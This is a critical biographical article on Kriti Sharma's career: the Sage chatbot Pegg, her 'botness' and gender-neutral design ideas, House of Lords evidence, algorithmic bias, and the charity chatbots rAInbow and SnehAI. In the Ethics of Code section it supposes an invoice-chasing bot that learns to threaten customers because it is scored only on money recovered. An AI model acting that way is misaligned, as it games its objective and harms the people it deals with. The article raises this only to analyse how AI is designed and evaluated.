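# Kriti Sharma: a career in AI products, AI ethics and legal technology

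## From computer science to the Pegg chatbot, 2010 to 2017

Kriti Sharma is a computer scientist and product executive from Rajasthan in India who builds AI software for businesses and campaigns for fairer AI design. She joined the British bank Barclays in 2011, the British accounting software company Sage in February 2016, and the market-research company GfK in November 2019. From October 2021 she ran legal technology products at the information company Thomson Reuters. Alongside these jobs, she founded the social enterprise AI for Good UK in 2018 and sat on the first board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body. Since July 2025 she has been chief executive of IFS Nexus Black, the unit of the software company IFS that builds AI for industrial customers.

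### Training and early awards

Sharma earned her first degree in India, although some online biographies say both of her degrees are from the University of St Andrews in Scotland. The best evidence is DQ India's *Google Awards Women Engineers*, a contemporary report on the 2010 winners of a Google India prize, which lists her as a student at Arya College of Engineering & Information Technology in Jaipur. A later profile, Asians in Tech's *Kriti Sharma*, names the University of Rajasthan. Both can be right, since Indian universities commonly award degrees for courses taught at affiliated colleges. She finished in 2010 and completed a master's in advanced computer science at St Andrews the following year. Enterprise Times (2016) reports that she built a "big data engine" while there.

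The Google prize was the most selective of her early awards. Google received more than 200 applications from women studying computer science, shortlisted 24 and chose eight. Google India (2010) also gives the number of winners as eight, and lists a prize of 100,000 rupees for each winner of the next round. The Anita Borg Institute's Pass-It-On award, which Sharma won in the same year for educational outreach to girls in Rajasthan, was smaller. Linux Today's *Pass-It-On Awards Program* describes grants of $500 to $1,000 that an online community of women in computing funded through donations.

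Her research fellowship is harder to assess. According to Asians in Tech, she was "elected" a Rajiv Gandhi Science Fellow at 21 for work on energy optimisation, with applications from astrophysics to bioinformatics, a broad range for an undergraduate. DeepAI's *Kriti Sen Sharma* reproduces a CV that closely matches hers under what looks like another researcher's name. It lists a 2009–10 summer research fellowship at JNCASR, a research centre in Bangalore. This is probably the same award, in which case it was a student placement rather than election to a learned society.

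### Barclays, 2011 to 2016

Sharma started at Barclays in September 2011, five months before the bank launched Pingit, an app for sending money between phones. Enterprise Times wrote that she "helped to launch" the app, while Asians in Tech wrote that she developed it and that it won an App Store "Best of 2012" award. "Helped to launch" is the safer description because she had joined so recently. The award was for a product that a large bank had built and marketed, not for her individual work.

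According to Asians in Tech, she later ran a team of data scientists at Barclays Africa, with the title of head of big data and advanced analytics. The team used machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data, to tailor financial services to individual customers as their data came in. The CV on DeepAI lists a different title for the same years, head of product for real-time big data analytics from 2014 to 2016, after she had worked as a product manager for online and mobile commerce. Neither account names a specific African product or a result, so it is hard to judge what the work achieved.

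### How Pegg worked

Nick Goode, who ran product management at Sage, persuaded Sharma to join as global director of mobile product management. Her first task was a chatbot. GovTech Singapore's *What's the big deal about (chat)bots?* (2016) defined chatbots as software that people interact with through conversational channels such as messaging and voice.

Sage estimated that 65 per cent of businesses kept their accounts in spreadsheets or on paper. Sharma told Mobile Ecosystem Forum (2017) that traditional interfaces were not working for people in these businesses, who were already using messaging apps all day. She also said that ordinary apps lose three quarters of their users within three days. A bot inside an app people already opened was meant to avoid that problem.

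Her team had a working version in about four months. It ran on a platform from the bot company Gupshup, which announced the partnership in Gupshup (2016). Sage presented the bot, by then called Pegg, at its Chicago conference on 26 July 2016 and released it as a free public beta. Channel Daily News reported from the launch that users didn't need a Pegg app or a password. They added Pegg as a contact in Facebook Messenger or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, and started typing.

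Sharma gave an example in ITPro's *Sage builds a "funny" accounting chatbot*. A business owner types that she has spent 10 on coffee with a client and attaches a photo. Pegg records an expense. Bots of this period generally got from the one to the other in a few steps:

1. The messaging app passes the text and the photo to the bot's software on a server.
2. The software sorts the message into one of the types it knows. Here that is "new expense", as opposed to "new income" or "question about past spending".
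3. It picks out the details that this type of entry needs: the amount (10), the category (coffee) and the purpose (a client meeting). The owner has not typed a currency or a date, so the software has to take them from her settings and the time of the message, or ask her.
4. It saves the entry, keeps the photo with it, and replies to confirm.

If the user asked a week later how much she had spent on coffee, the software recognised this as a question, found the coffee entries for those dates and added them up. Pegg could also tell her who owed her money or what she had earned last month. She did not need to be a Sage customer, because Pegg could keep the records itself.

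Bots of 2016 were weakest at the second step, because they could act only on the kinds of request their developers had prepared for. Enterprise Times saw a demonstration of Pegg a month before launch and found its range limited. The bot could log income from a client, a paid bill or an expense, but users could not yet ask it which customers were most likely to buy a given product. When users made requests the bot couldn't handle, Sage's developers had to extend the core software. Even Pegg's much-quoted sense of humour came about this way. Testers kept asking it what it was doing, so the developers gave it a stock answer, that it was daydreaming about purchase ledgers.

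There was good reason to limit what Pegg could learn from its users. In March 2016 Microsoft had released Tay, a chatbot that learned from strangers on Twitter and was repeating racist abuse within a day. When Enterprise Times asked Sharma about Tay, she replied that Pegg learned within strict limits: what it picked up from one user's habits stayed with that user, and only Sage changed the version everyone shared.

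Enterprise Times suspected that a well-made expense app might be more efficient than typing to a bot, and Sharma agreed that apps and desktop software still had their place. Love (2017), a colleague at Sage, raised a deeper problem in *Why are so many businesses looking to use a bot?*, pointing out that a bot can return the right data without being able to explain to the owner what the data mean. An owner with no financial training wants to know whether she can pay herself a salary this month, and she can't work that out from an income statement.

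### Reach, the claim to be first, and what became of Pegg

Biographies of Sharma often repeat that people in 85 countries were using Pegg within six weeks of its launch. The number may well be right, but it is a weak measure of success, because anyone with Facebook Messenger could try the bot for free, though only in English, and a single user was enough to add a country. In early 2017 Sage gave a fuller figure, reported in Accounting Today's *Sage adds chat bot and AI to cloud accounting software*, of 20,000 customers in 110 countries. That averages about 180 per country, and the total is under one per cent of the three million businesses that Mobile Ecosystem Forum counted as Sage users. It also does not show how many of the 20,000 were still logging expenses a month after they started.

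Sage's launch release, *Sage makes business as simple as sending a text with accounting bot* (2016), called Pegg "first-of-its-kind" and the accounting industry's first bot. Some of the press repeated this as fact, including Hypepotamus, which introduced Pegg as the world's first accounting chatbot. But PYMNTS (2016) noted in its launch coverage that the business-software company Tradeshift had released a chatbot for managing company spending a month earlier. Sage's claim holds only if "accounting" excludes spending control, a fine distinction given that Pegg's main advertised feature was logging expenses.

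Pegg's use then shifted away from its original purpose. In January 2017 Sage built Pegg into Sage One, its online accounting package for small firms, starting in the United States. By November 2018 Sage was describing Pegg as a platform for solving its own productivity problems. *Sage delivers 40 per cent reduction potential queries with AI-powered chatbot. Pegg* (2018) reported that Pegg had handled a million queries from customers and employees, most of them apparently about how to use Sage's products. The best-supported benefit was in customer service, where Sage credited the bot with a 12 per cent fall in calls, equal to the work of 11 full-time agents.

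Other numbers in the announcement are less reliable. The headline figure of 40 per cent is a forecast of the time that recruiters would save in the first year, and Sage had introduced the recruitment bot only the month before. The travel and expenses bot had answered a little over 1,500 staff questions since August, yet Sage credited it with saving 35 hours a week. That is at least 15 minutes per question, for questions such as when an expense claim would be paid.

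Sage was still using the Pegg name in October 2025, when its incident report *Pegg Bot* (2025) listed a live European service under that name, connected with an assistant for Sage's personnel software. That assistant works inside Microsoft Teams and, according to Sage's help page *Teams integration*, lets staff book holidays and managers approve them. For conversations about a company's finances, Sage now offers a different product, described in *Sage Copilot FAQs*.

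### Botness

While building Pegg, Sharma developed a design principle she called "botness", which held that a bot should be useful and openly a machine, and should not imitate a person. She told IT-Online that people automate a task because humans are not especially good at it, so a human is a poor model for the software that takes it over. Early testers also told her they liked that the bot did not pretend to be human.

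Botness rules out pretending to be a person but allows human manners. Sharma also wanted bots to have a likeable personality that adapts to the user, and she was pleased when people found Pegg funny. At the launch she said it was time for software "to learn how to talk like us". Pegg congratulated owners on a good month and was meant to nudge those who had stopped sending receipts.

Some of Sharma's own testers told her that Pegg reminded them of the days when a business had a personal relationship with its accountant or bank. They valued a human quality in it, which complicates the assumption behind botness that users who know they are talking to a machine will treat it as one, or at least will not miss the human. A conversation designer at Salesforce, which sells chatbots, observes that people tend to respond to bots as if they were human agents, whatever the design. The best argument for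 human-like assistants is that, if users bring the habits of conversation with them, a bot that follows those habits is easier to use than a stiff one.

The same designer advises making bots less robotic but does not recommend imitating humans, because a bot that seems too human can strike people as eerie. This is close to what Sharma did with Pegg. Stryker, writing for IBM in *How human should a chatbot be?*, doubts that any fixed rule exists. Botness seems right for bookkeeping, where the user wants to make a correct entry and leave quickly. It is less obviously right for a service that people turn to for comfort, and feedback from a few accounting testers is not enough to decide whether it suits one.

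### An assistant without a gender

Sharma also criticised the voices and names that companies gave their assistants. Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana all started out as female. In Bustle's *Kriti Sharma Wants To Change How We Make Artificial Intelligence Work*, she contrasted them with IBM's Watson, a business system with a male name, and according to The CEO Magazine she also cited Salesforce's Einstein as a male example. This pattern gave household tasks such as shopping lists to female assistants and business advice to male ones. She worried most about children, who were learning at home that they could order a female voice around without saying "please" or "thank you". She therefore made Pegg gender-neutral. In July 2018, New Hampshire Public Radio's *The Push For A Gender-Neutral Siri* described a group of marketing executives, technologists and academics with the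 same aim.

Users often don't perceive a gender-neutral design as neutral. When Brookings asked four leading voice assistants about their gender, all four replied that they had none, but users still tend to hear one in the voice. The roboticist Ayanna Howard told Marketplace that people will assign a gender even to a machine with no gender in its programming or its voice. Pegg communicated in text, so it had no voice to suggest a gender, but the introduction to Sharma's interview with Mobile Ecosystem Forum still refers to it as "him".

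The companies also had a reason for their choice. Blakemore (2024) explains in *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?* that most people prefer a woman's voice, and a firm that wants people to use its assistant will be reluctant to give it a voice they like less. Sharma could answer that this preference comes from the stereotype. That may be true, but ignoring the preference would still have a commercial cost.

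An experiment at Johns Hopkins University, which Change in Content summarises, gives Sharma some support but also shows a drawback of her remedy. When an assistant made a mistake, men were more likely to interrupt it if it had a feminine voice. Users interrupted a gender-neutral assistant less, but found it less warm. The persona therefore affects how people treat the machine. Sharma also fears for how children will treat women, which an experiment that counts interruptions of a voice assistant cannot confirm.

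Some companies have since taken a similar approach. At the time of the Brookings study, Google assigned its assistant's default voice at random and labelled the options by colour, although Siri, Alexa and Cortana still defaulted to a female voice in American English. The Next Web (2021) reported that developers were working on Q, a voice meant to sound neither male nor female.

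## Ethics advocate and government adviser, 2017 to 2021

Sharma's rules about personality and gender began as design decisions for one chatbot, Pegg. In June 2017 Sage published a broader set of principles drawn from that work and offered them to the rest of the industry. Over the next two years Sharma gave evidence to Parliament, joined two government advisory bodies and gave a TED talk that drew two million views.

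Sharma worked on AI ethics before her job title included the word "ethics". She was vice-president of "AI and Bots" when Sage published the principles, and Sage and the British government still called her vice-president of AI in the second half of 2018. The earliest dated use of the longer title seems to be from that November, when Don't Stop Us Now (2018), a podcast, introduced her on its page as Sage's "VP of AI and Ethics", a job she by then held part-time. The best estimate is therefore that her title changed in late 2018.

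### The Ethics of Code

Sharma presented the principles, called the Ethics of Code, to more than 1,000 Sage customers and partners in Toronto. Sage credits her with developing them in ITU's *AI*, an article on the website of the United Nations telecoms agency. As set out in *Sage shares core principles for designing AI for business* (2017), there are five:

1. AI should reflect the diversity of its users, so developers need ways to filter bias out of the data it learns from.
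2. AI must be accountable for its decisions, as human experts are, and so must the people who use it.
3. Developers should reward AI for "showing its workings".
4. AI should level the playing field, for instance through voice technology for people with dyslexia, poor sight or limited mobility.
5. AI will replace some jobs but must also create others, and people will need training for them.

The third principle, the most technical, refers to reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores a system's behaviour and the system learns to do whatever scores well. Sage wanted the score to depend on how a system reached its result as well as on the result. If a bot that chases unpaid invoices is scored only on the money it recovers, one that threatens customers may score higher than a polite one. A score that also counts conduct would correct this, but Sage did not say how to measure conduct.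 Rewarding good conduct also does not make a system show its workings, which is the aim stated in the principle's heading.

Sage said that Pegg complied fully with the principles, but none of them includes a test, so it is unclear what would have counted as a failure to comply.

### Evidence to the House of Lords

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence questioned Sharma on 7 November 2017, in a session on business uses of AI. The transcript in the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* identifies her as the witness for Sage. James Luke of IBM and Andrew de Rozairo of the German software company SAP appeared with her.

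She began with productivity, citing Sage's research that businesses spent 120 days a year on administration, at a cost to the economy of £34 billion. Although her job was to sell AI, she told the committee that firms could automate many processes without it.

She described the Ethics of Code and added her botness rule against imitating people, which is not among its five headings. She said that people trust other people, so a machine that passes for a person gets trust on false grounds. Luke doubted that there was any reason to single out AI from other computer systems. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, had given the committee a possible reason three weeks earlier. A chatbot or a care robot can lead someone to believe that it cares about them, and he thought this potential for deception needed special ethical attention.

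Sharma's proposals for enforcement were weaker. She worried that ethics work depended on volunteers inside companies, but when the Bishop of Oxford asked which body should regulate it, she answered, "I would not even call it regulation." She compared her proposal to a company's social media policy. Senior executives would take responsibility, and the government would help companies agree on a checklist for their boards. She accepted the chairman's description of this as "comply or explain", under which a company either follows a code or explains why it does not. All three witnesses opposed a separate AI regulator. Sharma's reason was that finance, tax and healthcare differ too much for generic rules.

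Baroness Grender told the witnesses that guidelines felt "a little passive" as an answer to prejudice. Voluntary guidelines would do little for a job applicant whom biased software had already rejected. Sharma replied that in her own work she built diverse datasets, looked actively for bias and avoided giving bots a gender. She also asked the government to fund research on detecting bias, as it already funded robotics, and wanted researchers to publish their datasets with their papers so that others could check the results. She thought the EU's new data protection law, the GDPR, dealt with explanations of automated decisions well enough for the time being.

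Her final recommendation was that schools let every child try AI before choosing whether to study computing. She expected teaching to change because AI was beginning to write its own code.

Sage returned to the subject in August 2018 with a position paper, announced in *Sage Calls for Businesses to Define the Ethical Principles that Guide AI* (2018). Sharma herself kept using the original five principles. *AI Ethics* (MacDonald, 2019) reports that her opening talk at a librarians' conference in July 2019 was a five-point guide that began with the diversity of users.

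### Two advisory bodies

A year after the hearing, the government appointed Sharma to the first board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). Two of the peers who had questioned her, Baroness Rock and the Bishop of Oxford, also joined the board. The government said it had chosen the members through an open competition, and their two-year terms began on 26 November 2018. Computer Weekly's *Jeremy Wright announces Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation board* noted that the Lords committee had identified ethics as a field in which Britain could have an advantage over other countries, so the new body also had a commercial purpose.

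The CDEI's job, as the government described it in *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics*, was to look for gaps in the rules on data and AI, set out good practice, and advise ministers on where they needed new policy or regulation, though the centre could not make rules itself.

One of its first two projects was on bias in algorithmic decisions, Sharma's main subject. But the government announced both projects at the same time as the board, before any member's term had started, so the choice of projects is not evidence of her influence.

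In May 2019 she also joined the AI Council, a committee of experts from business, universities and public bodies. According to *Leading experts appointed to AI Council to supercharge the UK's artificial intelligence*, the council was meant to help the AI industry grow and to promote the adoption and ethical use of AI. Its first topics were data and ethics, adoption, skills and diversity. Sharma and Dame Patricia Hodgson, a former chair of the broadcasting regulator Ofcom, were the only people on both bodies. The government now listed Sharma as the founder of AI for Good and did not mention Sage.

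No published recommendation from either body can be traced to her personally, which is normal because committees publish collectively. Her membership therefore shows her standing with the government but not whether she influenced policy. That standing was useful to her, as when her New Statesman byline that June described her as a technology adviser to the British government and the United Nations (Sharma, 2019).

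### Honours

Most of Sharma's honours from this period date from 2017 and 2018. The reasons given below for the honours come mainly from her biography at IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, rather than from the awarding bodies.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 30 Under 30, technology | Forbes | Advances in AI |
| 2017 | Recode 100 | Recode, a technology news site | Influence in technology |
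| 2017 | Civic Leader at its first summit | Obama Foundation | Work on ethical technology |
| 2018 | Young Leader for the Sustainable Development Goals | United Nations | No individual reason given |

The government's CDEI announcement confirms the Forbes and United Nations entries and their years. The Obama Foundation entry was an invitation, which Sage linked to the Ethics of Code in a text published by IT News Africa (2018). The IAPP biography calls for some caution because it also describes her as a vice-president of AI at Barclays, which does not match the other accounts of her time there. Some lists of her honours include a Points of Light award, which British prime ministers give to volunteers. Neither the biography nor the government's announcement mentions this award, and its year and the reason for it remain unconfirmed.

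### How bias gets into a system

Sharma's best-known account of algorithmic bias, meaning systematic unfairness to a group in a system's outputs, is her TEDxWarwick talk, *How to keep human bias out of AI*. Silicon Republic (2019) dated it to March 2019 and reported more than a million views in its first week. In the talk, Sharma described a manager who has hired mostly men and now uses AI to find the company's next technology leader. The software learns from his records that programmers are more often men. It can then easily come to treat men as better programmers and start to screen women out. Sharma said people would object if a manager did this openly, but they accept it "because a machine made the decision".

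In the talk, she proposed that people notice their own biases and those of machines, that diverse teams build the technology, and that developers give it diverse experiences to learn from. *Making Artificial Intelligence Work for Everyone* (Jefferson and Sharma, 2019), an interview with the think tank Chatham House that September, discussed similar topics but focused more on what people do with the results.

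Sharma had told the Lords that creating diverse datasets was "not that hard". That is too optimistic for her own hiring example. If the manager considered 100 men and 100 equally good women, and hired 30 of the men and 10 of the women, software trained to predict his choices would rate women lower. Adding the records of 1,000 more women whom he judged in the same way would make the dataset more diverse, but he would still have hired only 10 per cent of the women, and the software would still rate them lower. The problem is that the software predicts the manager's decisions. The company would have to train it on something better, such as performance in the job, but it has no such data for the people he turned away.

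De Rozairo gave the Lords a more persuasive reason for optimism, arguing that a company can correct bias it finds in its training data and the machine will then behave consistently, whereas a person who learns of their own bias may find it very hard to change.

Sharma drew on her own experience when she spoke about diversity in teams. When she answered questions on technical forums under her own name and photo, people asked what qualified her to talk about AI. She made a new profile with a picture of a cat wearing a jet pack and a name that did not reveal her gender, and the comments stopped. She also cited a study of a coding platform in which women who hid their gender had their code accepted 4 per cent more often than men. Her experience and the study are evidence of prejudice against women who write software, but they do not show that mixed teams write fairer software. That claim is plausible,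 since people who have met a problem are more likely to test for it. At Chatham House, she widened the idea of a diverse team to include anthropologists, ethicists and lawyers.

Her last point was that the same prediction can do very different amounts of harm depending on how people use it. A low score does less damage if it prompts a recruiter to reread an application than if it automatically rejects the applicant. She asked whether organisations should use such results "in a purely automated way", and described adding a good deal of human judgement to a sexual health project in India. Human review has limits too, since the bias in her hiring example began with the manager's own judgement.

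### Work after automation

Sharma also told Chatham House about one of her own automation projects. The workers' jobs were 80 per cent routine tasks and 20 per cent difficult ones. Her team automated the routine tasks, expecting to free people for more interesting work. Instead, the workers now had difficult work all the time.

In a 40-hour week, this raises each worker's hours of hard work from 8 to 40. Each worker can handle about five times as many hard cases, if they can keep up the pace. If the number of hard cases stays the same, the employer needs only a fifth of the staff, or everyone can work an 8-hour week. Sharma asked whether the remaining workers should get more pay, more breaks or different training. The employer could fund any of these from the savings, but the technology doesn't require it to.

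She did not name the project or give figures for tiredness, mistakes or resignations. The 80/20 example is still valuable because it goes against the argument that she and her industry usually made. Two years earlier she had told the Lords that accountants were ready to give up routine work and become advisers, but the example suggests that routine work had also given people some rest.

In the same interview she criticised the "modern-day sweatshop" jobs that the AI industry was creating. Companies outsource data labelling, and some workers spend their days tagging hate speech so that algorithms can learn to detect it. She called for fair pay and safe conditions. This is an awkward problem for the Ethics of Code, whose first principle is that developers should filter bias and "negative sentiment" out of their data, because someone usually has to read the material first.

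### Her view of catastrophic risk

Sharma has consistently argued that fear of AI taking over distracts from the harm it already does. In the week of the Lords hearing, she wrote in HuffPost UK's *Ethics And AI* that AI "is not an impending technology apocalypse; it is part of everyday life". The previous month, in a Fortune article about the humanoid robot Sophia, Sharma (2017) had called for lasting ethical standards and argued that society's task was to make AI improve lives, not become more human-like. In her TED talk, she said robot overlords were "not the problem we should be focusing on" and called bias "a bigger risk with AI, that we need to fix first".

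In the 2019 UN News interview *Human error far more dangerous than Artificial Intelligence*, Lennon summarised Sharma's view that people should worry about how they choose to use the technology and should not assume that AI tools are free of prejudice. Sharma was blunter a few years later, while at Thomson Reuters, when she said in New Statesman's *The Policy Ask with Kriti Sharma* that it pained her to see the debate "skewed towards existential risks and fear-mongering".

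Much of this argument is about priorities and leaves open whether a catastrophe is possible. She has written little on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The third principle in the Ethics of Code comes closest, proposing to reward systems for acting in line with human values. In the TED talk she treated the matter as largely settled, saying that AI is "entirely within our control" and that people get to teach it the right values.

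People who worry about loss of control dispute that premise. They can also point out that her hiring example is a small alignment failure. The company wanted good programmers, but the software learned to copy a manager's habits, and nobody noticed until it had done harm. A more capable system with the same kind of fault could do more damage and be harder to stop. If preventing that takes years of research, the research cannot wait until developers have fixed bias.

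The two concerns are compatible. Konstantinos Karachalios, who ran the standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE, raised both with the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence three weeks before Sharma appeared. He warned that data-gathering was already eroding privacy and democracy. He also recalled Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 ignored a computer's false warning of an American attack, and said that people must always be able to override machines.

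Sharma's best defence is that ministers and journalists who spend their time on a speculative disaster have less for an applicant whom a biased system has just turned down. Schneier on Security (2023) described a debate split among people concerned with far-future risks, people alarmed by present problems, and people with commercial or national security motives, and argued that the quarrel was undermining society's ability to deal with AI at all. That supports her complaint about the debate, but the criticism applies equally to those who dismiss the other side's concern as fear-mongering.

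Her view of regulation changed more than her view of risk. In 2017 she had told the Lords that generic rules for AI would be hard to write. In the New Statesman interview she wanted a "globally aligned, cross-industry regulatory framework" and praised the EU's AI Act, which places stricter duties on riskier uses. Asked which law she would pass, she suggested one that would show people the sources behind an AI's recommendation, or one that would make clear whether they were dealing with a machine or a human, which would make botness a legal duty.

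## AI for Good UK and its chatbots, from 2018

Sharma founded AI for Good UK to build AI tools with charities for people poorly served by commercial software. It is a small social enterprise in London and is not connected to the United Nations telecoms agency's "AI for Good" summits. Its main products were the chatbots rAInbow, for people facing domestic abuse in South Africa, and SnehAI, for young people in India with questions about sex and reproductive health. Both attracted thousands of users, but their makers mostly published message counts, which don't measure whether anyone became safer or healthier.

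### Founding date and funding

Sources disagree about the founding year, but 2018 has the best support. AI for Good's own history gives that year, as did Sharma in a 2021 DataIQ interview, *Kriti Sharma, Founder and Chair, AI for Good*. Rightmove's *Directorate Change* (2023), the property website's announcement of her board appointment, gives 2017. It may have confused the founding with her decision to devote her career to this work, which she says she made that year. The announcement also says that she received her Points of Light award for creating AI for Good. Some biographies date the founding to January 2018. This is plausible, and it would explain why World Justice Project's *Project Pitch and Q&A*, a 2021 competition entry, wrongly gives that month for rAInbow's launch, which came ten months later.

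Sharma and her team won a Facebook AI hackathon with a prototype of rAInbow in 2016, before AI for Good UK existed. IOL (2018) reported at the launch that the project was funded by Sage Foundation, the charitable arm of the company where Sharma was still leading AI. The third partner was the Soul City Institute, a South African social justice organisation. Nearly all the public information about rAInbow comes from these partners, who had reason to present it favourably.

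### How rAInbow worked

Soul City ran interviews and focus groups with women who had experienced abuse. Sharma told W24 (2018) that survivors wanted a companion that would not judge them and would let them go at their own pace. The partners launched the chatbot in Johannesburg on 15 November 2018. Josina Machel, an activist and survivor of abuse, spoke in support of it, saying it could validate a woman's feelings when she had nothing else to turn to.

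A user searched for "Hi rAInbow" in Facebook Messenger and messaged a bot named Bo. She didn't have to download an app or give her name. She could ask what the signs of abuse were, or write that her partner hit her and ask for help. Bo replied with information about abuse, her rights and where to find support. It also offered stories about characters in similar situations, so that she could compare her relationship with theirs without describing her own. In 2021, Sharma told DataIQ that the bot also offered safety assessments and exit plans.

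The bot was meant to direct users to human services. According to the World Justice Project entry, it suggested services based on the problem the user described. The entry does not specify how urgent a message had to be before Bo stopped offering stories and told the user to call someone.

Users' language made that judgement harder. A year after the launch, the Soul City Institute reported that only one user in 1,000 called what was happening "violence". Others wrote things like "something doesn't feel right", so software that searched for obvious words would have missed most of these users.

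### The case for a machine

Sharma used a chatbot because she believed shame and fear of judgement stop people from talking to a person. In the 2019 Chatham House interview, she said that a human "might not be the most suitable to talk to" at the very start. She wanted the bot to help someone take a first step and then direct them to human services, not to replace those services.

This theory is reasonable, and the focus groups support it, but the usage data add little evidence. In NaijaTechGuide's *Insights from AI Smart Companion could Advance efforts against Domestic Abuse*, Sharma and Joanne van der Walt of Sage Foundation wrote that victims don't want to speak to another person about their situations. They based this on people who had chosen to use a chatbot, who would be expected to have that preference.

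A simpler advantage was that the bot worked at night. Soul City reported that use was three times higher after hours. If that compares totals, even use throughout the day would account for much of the difference, because a weekday has 16 hours outside nine-to-five and only eight inside, making after-hours use twice as high. Still, the figure suggests real demand when many support services are closed.

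Survivors in a later European study had mixed feelings about using a chatbot for support. In *Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse*, Lombard, Butterby and colleagues (2025) concluded that a chatbot could help but could also do harm if governments or charities used it instead of investing in prevention. Sharma had ruled out using rAInbow that way, but a funder with a limited budget might not rule it out.

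### What 350,000 consultations means

Sharma told Chatham House in September 2019 that rAInbow had held over 350,000 "consultations" with women. These were almost certainly individual messages, though the word suggests separate requests for help.

The best evidence is the Soul City Institute's *rAInbow*, a page on the partner's own website. It reports 821,802 "messages exchanged" with 17,652 users. Other accounts, including a 2019 IOL article by Sharma and van der Walt, give similar totals but call them conversations.

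| Date | Total | What the source calls them | Users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 200,000 | Conversations | 7,000 | IOL |
| September 2019 | 350,000 | Consultations | Not given | Jefferson and Sharma |
| November 2019 | 800,000 | Conversations | 16,000 | Soul City Institute |
| Undated | 821,802 | Messages exchanged | 17,652 | Soul City Institute |
| 2021 | 1 million | Conversations | 20,000 | World Justice Project |

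The undated total works out at about 47 messages per user, which is normal for one or two chats but would be a remarkably high number of separate conversations. The 350,000 therefore probably involved between 7,000 and 16,000 people. The bot also sent some of the messages. SnehAI, the Indian chatbot, sent 62 per cent of all messages in its chats, and with a similar split a typical rAInbow user would have written about 18.

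Even a correct count of users would not show that anyone became safer. Some users were friends or relatives of victims, and others were presumably just curious. A woman who used rAInbow might have stayed with a violent partner, or left for other reasons. Sharma and van der Walt wrote that users had a lower awareness of verbal abuse before chatting to the bot, but gave no measurement from before or after.

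A better evaluation was possible. *Effects of digital chatbot on gender attitudes* describes a randomised trial of different chatbots in South Africa in 2021, with 19,643 women aged 18 to 24. Some received no chatbot, and the others received plain information about sexual health, a chatbot with game elements, or a drama in voice notes. In short quizzes, the researchers asked about gender attitudes and about partner violence in the past month. Because assignment was random, a difference in violence between the groups would be evidence that a chatbot had an effect. rAInbow's anonymity made follow-up harder, but asking users questions inside the chat would have been a start.

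The partners also hoped that rAInbow's data would guide policy. Soul City overstated its value by describing it as the first solid data on domestic violence in South Africa. The conversations can show how some victims describe abuse, but not how common any kind of abuse is, because the users all had a phone, a Facebook account and money for mobile data, and many had come through paid advertising. In Soul City's speech at the launch, *‘What would happen if one woman…’*, Makutoane (2018) pointed out that South African data prices were among the highest in the world and kept poor women offline.

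### A shared phone and a wrong answer

The most serious privacy risk was that a partner would look through the user's phone. According to Sharma and van der Walt, about 30 per cent of rAInbow's users thought it acceptable for a partner to check their phone and insist on knowing whom they were talking to. The women who most needed to ask for help privately may have been the least able to do so.

The safeguards worked better against stigma than against this kind of surveillance. The makers promised confidentiality, anonymised conversations before using them to improve the bot, and let users leave a chat quickly and return later. Makutoane said the neutral name would help shield users from abusive partners. But the name protects a user only until someone opens the chat, and leaving a Messenger conversation does not delete it.

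A wrong answer could also be dangerous. One sample question at the launch was "I feel threatened in my relationship. Can you help?" A woman might send that after a bad month, or while her partner was breaking down the door. A story about someone in a similar relationship could help in the first case but waste vital minutes in the second. Even good general advice can be risky, since a violent partner may react badly to a changed password or a packed bag.

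Sharma said that rAInbow would never tell victims what to do or put them at risk. Giving information rather than instructions reduces the danger, as does writing the content with people who support victims face to face. But these precautions can't justify the word "never", particularly for a product that Makutoane described on the same day as still in a "developmental stage".

Checking such advice is difficult even for specialists. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), three coders with experience or training in victim advocacy rated 250 chatbot answers about abuse through technology. Their agreement on whether an answer took proper account of risk was only 0.27 on a common scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.71 on another measure that is less sensitive to one rating being much more common than the others. They settled their differences by discussion and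 did not trust software to do the rating.

### SnehAI

SnehAI began with a request from the Population Foundation of India, a charity that had made a popular television drama about a doctor named Sneha. She gives up a lucrative practice in Mumbai and returns to her village after her sister dies from a forced abortion. The charity and AI for Good launched the chatbot, based on Sneha's name and personality, on Facebook Messenger in April 2019. It used Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many young Indians speak.

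The main study of the chatbot is *An Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Young People’s Sexual and Reproductive Health*, by Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2022). The first version, which 84 adolescents and 19 adults helped design, used menus and ready-made replies. The second, from April 2020, also accepted typed questions. It compared each question with a list of prepared patterns, which allowed for slang and misspellings. If nothing matched, a Microsoft language service estimated what the user wanted. Users could also watch videos, follow stories about consent or bullying, and take quizzes. The chatbot gave the numbers of two national helplines, one for reproductive health and one for gender-based violence, but users could not call them from inside the chat.

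From May to September 2020, SnehAI exchanged 8.17 million messages with 135,263 people, who spent an average of 7.6 minutes on it. About half of users' messages, roughly 1.6 million, were typed text. The software handled 99,936 of these, about 6 per cent, as questions on the six health and social topics that the study tracked. These figures don't support the claim in Wang and colleagues' summary that almost half of users' messages were texts of deeply personal questions and concerns. But 99,936 is still a lot of questions that many of these users might have been too embarrassed to ask a doctor.

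Only 6.8 per cent of the users were female, although one of the project's aims was to advance the health of women and girls. Limited access to Facebook explains only part of the gap. Women made up 22 per cent of Indian Facebook users, and at that share SnehAI would have had about 30,000 female users, but it had 9,198. The study suggests that women were less comfortable discussing sex and more worried about privacy. Messenger saved the whole chat, so a controlling husband could find his wife's questions about contraception, a risk the study notes.

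Some men sent SnehAI sexual or abusive messages. A few asked which tablets they could give to girls who were unwilling to have sex. Wang and colleagues report that the team monitored and flagged abusive behaviour, but do not say how the bot answered those men.

SnehAI also strained Sharma's principle of botness because a trusted doctor's personality was central to its appeal, even though it disclosed that it was a machine. It introduced itself as Dr Sneha, who works in a hospital, and then asked users to choose an option meant to make clear that they were talking to a chatbot. Many went on to call it "Doctor" or "older sister", and some asked for Dr Sneha's WhatsApp number. This is close to the misplaced trust Sharma had warned the Lords about.

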